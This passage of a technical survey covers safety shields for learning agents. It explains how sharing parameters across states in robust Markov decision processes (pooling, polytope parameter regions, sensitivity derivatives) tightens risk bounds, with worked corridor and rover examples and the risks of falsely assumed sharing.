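The table shows the time needed to settle a given share of the parameter range, using the faster of two solvers and a 900-second limit.

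| What varies | 60% | 85% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift r, with w = 1 | 57 s | 83 s | 83 s |
| Noise factor w, with r = 0 | 46 s | 91 s | over 900 s |
| Both | 77 s | 144 s | 177 s |

When only w varies, the action 0.6 never moves the walk down as long as w is at most 0.8. These values make up 90% of the range and require no reasoning about probabilities. The program ran out of time just before reaching the values where chance begins to matter. No test had more than two parameters.

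## Learning shared parameters in place of separate intervals, 2026

Most of the learned shields described so far keep a separate interval for each transition probability. When one quantity, such as the slipperiness of a floor, affects the transition probabilities in many states, this wastes information because attempts in one state don't narrow the intervals in the others. The worst-case analysis can also combine values that cannot occur together.

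Suppose a crash takes two events in a row, one with probability θ₁ and the next with probability 1−θ₁, and the data give an interval from 0.4 to 0.7 for each. An interval MDP allows both probabilities to be 0.7, so its worst-case crash probability is 0.49, although no single value of θ₁ gives more than 0.25.

### Two intervals for one slip probability

The corridor shows the drawback of keeping the data apart. Suppose the engineers know that q is 0.2. The robot has tried short 400 times and slipped 40 times, so it has made 40 moves on the ledge, where it slipped 4 times. Both frequencies are 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability is within √(ln 40 / (2N)) of the observed frequency after N attempts, with 95% confidence.

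| Use of the data | Highest p at the entrance | Highest p on the ledge | Worst-case risk of short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.168 | 0.315 | 0.060 |
| Separate, 95% for both together | 0.174 | 0.334 | 0.066 |
| All 440 attempts pooled | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.031 |

With θ = 0.05, short fails the threshold under separate intervals but passes with pooled data. Nearly all of the difference comes from the ledge, where 40 attempts alone are too few for a precise estimate. The second row corrects for the chance that either of two intervals is wrong, which widens the gap.

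Long also fails the threshold, so under separate intervals the fallback would still let the robot take short, but without evidence that the risk is below 0.05. If q were 0.04 instead, separate intervals would allow only long, while pooled data would allow both actions.

The gap grows with the number of states. In a gridworld with 225 states and five actions, if the slip probability were the same everywhere, 738 attempts in total would be enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With a separate interval for each of the 1,125 state-action pairs, every pair needs about 2,140 attempts, or 2.4 million in total, because the intervals share the permitted error probability. Brorholt and colleagues' PAC estimator divides that probability among even more intervals, one for each transition.

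In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) tested pooling for agents that improve an earlier policy using a fixed dataset. Their program pools the data from two state-action pairs if their transitions have the same expressions. In a gridworld and a rock-paper-scissors game, this made the data more than 100 times as effective.

### From counts to a region of parameter values

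Pooling works only for transitions with exactly the same expression. Schnitzer and colleagues also combine data from transitions whose expressions differ but contain the same parameters. They assume the engineers know the parametric MDP except for the parameter values. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known weights and θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels.

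The method turns counts into a region in three steps:

1. Pool the counts of all transitions that have the same expression.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each expression. If the overall error probability is δ and there are m expressions with unknown values, each interval may be wrong with probability at most δ/m.
3. Keep only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals at once.

For two parameters, an interval from l to u gives the condition l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u, which describes a strip between two parallel lines. The strips overlap in a polygon. With more parameters, the overlap is a polytope, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a polygon.

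Suppose the success probability is θ₁ at one position, where its interval is 0.6 to 0.7, and ½θ₁ + ½θ₂ at another, where its interval is 0.5 to 0.55. The pairs (θ₁, θ₂) that satisfy both intervals form a parallelogram with corners (0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.5), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3). At a third position, which the rover has never visited, the success probability is ¼θ₁ + ¾θ₂. Separate intervals would allow any value from 0 to 1 there, but the pairs in the parallelogram give only values from 0.4 to 0.525.

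If an expression multiplies parameters, the region of values that fit the data has curved edges. Schnitzer and colleagues enclose each product in four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope. The enclosure contains the whole region and slightly more, so it never excludes a value that fits the data.

### Computing a policy from the region

The ideal policy would have the best worst case over the region, with the same parameter values applying in every state. Finding it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore offer three approximations, all of which use robust value iteration:

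- Let each state-action pair pick its own point in the region. In every round, the program solves a linear program for each pair, which means minimising a linear function under linear inequalities.
- Compute the lowest and highest value of each expression over the region once, and use them as the bounds of an interval MDP. This takes two linear programs per expression.
- Enclose the region in a box with one interval per parameter, and derive the bounds of all expressions from the box. This takes two linear programs per parameter.

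Like parameter lifting, these approximations let a parameter take different values in different states, but only after the shared data have narrowed its range. In the example with θ₁ and 1−θ₁, the two intervals together leave θ₁ between 0.4 and 0.6. All three approximations reduce the worst case from 0.49 to 0.36, which is still above the true limit of 0.25.

The box can discard much of the information in the data. For the rover, it lets θ₁ range from 0.6 to 0.7 and θ₂ from 0.3 to 0.5, so the success probability at the third position can range from 0.375 to 0.55.

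With probability at least 1−δ, the region contains the true parameter values. When it does, every policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its true value. By the same reasoning, a shield's upper bounds on risk would hold for all state-action pairs at once. However, the theorem covers only one dataset. If a shield uses ten successive models with δ = 0.001, the chance that at least one region misses the true values can be up to 1%.

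### The measurements

Schnitzer and colleagues built the method into PRISM and tested it on six kinds of models, with 100,000 randomly sampled runs per model and 99.9% confidence. The table gives each version's proven bounds for the policy that is best in the true model. The bounds are on the probability of success for the aircraft and the rover, the expected final amount of money for the betting games, and the expected cost for customer engagement.

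| Model | States | Pooling only | One interval per expression | One point per state-action pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 (688 s) | 0.754 to 0.850 (883 s) | 0.769 to 0.838 (4,464 s) |
| Rover | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 (92 s) | 0.488 to 0.515 (115 s) | over 2 h |
| Betting | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 (25 s) | 56.5 to 65.5 (53 s) | 56.5 to 65.5 (38 s) |
| Customer engagement | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 (70 s) | 41.3 to 43.8 (66 s) | 41.3 to 43.8 (95 s) |
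| Two betting games | 151,556 | 13 to 110 (21 s) | over 2 h | over 2 h |

The baseline already pools equal expressions, so the gain over fully separate intervals would be larger. Using one interval per expression gives most of the benefit and usually takes little extra time. It fails on the model of two betting games because it needs two linear programs for each of the 185,209 expressions. The box finished on that model in 666 seconds, with bounds of 25.4 and 31.7. But on a smaller customer model, the box gave bounds of 16.6 and 5,422, while pooling alone gave 38.4 and 49.3.

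One of the published results for a medium-sized model of an underwater glider must be wrong. The main table lists bounds of 62.3 and 20,001 with pooling, and 58.8 and 59.1 with one interval per expression. The second range should lie inside the first, but the two do not overlap.

### A new calculation after every update

In a further test, the agent learned while it acted. Whenever the number of attempts doubled for some state-action pair, the program rebuilt the model from all the data and solved it again. Schnitzer and colleagues used smaller models here because of these repeated calculations, with 5,139 states for the rover. Their most precise version needed up to ten times fewer runs than pooling alone to prove the same performance.

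The method therefore improves each synthesis but still requires a new one after every update. For a shield, it would give tighter risk bounds from the same data, but the linear programs would make each update somewhat slower.

Sharing parameters could still make updates less frequent. Under the doubling rule, a count that reaches a million triggers about 20 updates, and thousands of state-action pairs can each trigger their own. If the program instead tracked one pooled count for a shared slip probability, a million attempts would trigger about 20 updates in total, however many states the floor covers.

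Sharing parameters also makes preparation more realistic. The rover model in the table has about a million transitions but only six parameters, so boxes prepared in advance would need to cover only those six. As future work, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest merging equivalent states in the parametric model, which would also make each calculation smaller.

### Finding the parameter that needs more data

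An extra attempt is most useful where a parameter is both uncertain and influential. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) measures influence with derivatives. For a Markov chain, the program solves the usual linear equations at the current parameter values, then solves the differentiated equations once for each parameter.

Take the corridor robot that always takes short, with x and y as the crash probabilities at the entrance and on the ledge. Differentiating x = p · y and y = p + (1−p) · x with respect to p gives

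x′ = y + p · y′

y′ = 1 − x + (1−p) · x′.

At p = 0.1, x is about 0.011 and y about 0.11, so the slope x′ is about 0.23.

A parameter's influence on the result is, by itself, a poor basis for choosing what to sample. In an example by Badings and colleagues, a vehicle must deliver a package across five types of terrain, each with its own slip probability. The estimated probabilities give an average trip of 25.5 steps, while the true average is 21.6. The example also shows how much one more sample would change the upper bound on the number of steps.

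| Terrain | Samples | Estimated slip probability | Derivative of steps by slip probability | Change in upper bound per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Terrain 4 has the most influence, but it already has 60 samples, so another sample of terrain 1 helps far more. The vehicle never crosses terrain 3, so sampling it has no effect.

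The same is true of the corridor with separate intervals. The worst-case risk of short is more than twice as sensitive to the slip probability at the entrance as to the one on the ledge. But an extra attempt on the ledge lowers the risk bound about 14 times as much as one at the entrance, because the ledge has only 40 attempts so far.

For models with many parameters, solving a single linear program can identify the most influential one without computing every derivative. For a chain with 80,000 states and 1,000 parameters, this took 49 seconds, compared with an estimated 613 seconds for all the derivatives. In two learning experiments, sampling the parameter with the strongest effect on the bound approached the true value faster than three other strategies, including uniform sampling and choosing the widest interval.

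These experiments assumed that the program could sample any parameter. A shielded robot must slip before it can collect data on the ledge, so the most informative attempt may be one that the shield should prevent. The method also covers only Markov chains, so a shield would have to fix a policy before computing derivatives. Badings and colleagues leave models with choices to future work.

### Can a derivative show that the shield stays the same?

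If a new estimate differs only slightly from the old one, a derivative could predict the new risks without another synthesis. In the corridor with q = 0.2, the risk of short at p = 0.1 is 0.011, below θ = 0.05. If the estimate rises to p = 0.25, the predicted risk with a slope of 0.23 is 0.011 + 0.15 · 0.23, or about 0.045, so the shield would keep allowing short. But the curve gets steeper as p grows, and the actual risk is 0.077, which is above θ.

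A reliable test needs an upper limit on the slope over the entire change. In the corridor, the slope is at most 0.51 for p up to 0.2. Starting from p = 0.1, the risk therefore stays below 0.05 at least up to

0.1 + 0.039 / 0.51 ≈ 0.176.

The program can keep the old shield for all estimates up to this value. The true limit is about 0.205, so the test excludes some estimates for which the old shield would still work.

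Finding a limit on the slope is harder in larger models because the limit must hold across a whole region of parameter values. According to Badings and colleagues, bounding the effect of a change is as hard as the general verification problem when states depend on several shared parameters. The derivative can also fail to exist where the safest policy changes or where the worst case jumps from one end of an interval to the other. Keeping the old policy fixed avoids the kinks from policy changes and still gives an upper bound on the risk.

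Computing the derivatives takes little time when there are few parameters, because under a fixed policy, solving one system of equations per parameter gives the derivatives for all states. A separate parameter for every transition would require solving thousands of such systems. One round of robust value iteration can check the old risk bounds without derivatives or a limit on their size, so derivatives are more useful for deciding where to collect data than whether to skip an update.

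### When states do not share a probability

Even if states really do share a parameter, an unlucky estimate of it affects every state that uses it. In three of the five environments Engelen and colleagues tested, some runs ended with a worse policy than they started with, and pooling made these losses more severe. In the rock-paper-scissors game, requiring 1,000 samples instead of 200 before trusting an estimate suppressed the effect. All losses stayed within the limits the method allows.

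If two different slip probabilities are treated as one shared parameter, the guarantee is false. Suppose the ledge is wet, so the robot slips there with probability 0.5 and at the entrance with probability 0.1. The true risk of short is 0.053, just above the threshold. The robot slips 40 times in 400 attempts at the entrance and 20 times in 40 attempts on the ledge. The pooled frequency is 0.136, with an upper limit of 0.201. The computed risk of short is then at most 0.048, so the shield allows it.

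More data make the pooled risk bound worse. With ten times as many attempts in the same proportions, it falls to 0.028, about half the true risk. Separate intervals still give a valid bound, but with the original 440 attempts it is 0.126, far above the true risk.

The method of Schnitzer and colleagues can detect some modelling errors. If the model is correct, the probability that no parameter values satisfy all the intervals is at most δ, so an empty region suggests an error. For the rover, the region would be empty if the intervals were 0.6 to 0.7 for θ₁, 0.2 to 0.3 for θ₂ and 0.55 to 0.6 for their average, because the first two intervals limit the average to at most 0.5.

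This test would miss the wet ledge. The program pools equal expressions before it builds the region, so the entrance and the ledge together give a single interval for p, and some value of p always fits it. When the region is empty, the program can return to intervals taken directly from the data, but this protects against false sharing only if those intervals are unpooled.

Comparing the separate intervals before pooling would reveal the error here. The interval is 0.032 to 0.168 for the entrance and 0.285 to 0.715 for the ledge, so they do not overlap. But if the true probability on the ledge were 0.25 and the robot slipped there 10 times in 40, the intervals would overlap and the program would pool the data. With enough attempts in these proportions, the pooled risk would converge to about 0.014, although the true risk would be 0.027. The program would therefore have to repeat the comparison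 as the data grow.

Engineers can also assume that two probabilities are similar rather than equal. In the corridor, they could label the slip probability p at the entrance and p + d on the ledge, with d between −0.05 and 0.05. The method accepts such expressions because they are linear. If the entrance data limit p to at most 0.168, the ledge probability is at most 0.218 and the risk of short is at most 0.042, so the shield can allow it. This guarantee holds as long as the two slip probabilities differ by no more than 0.05.
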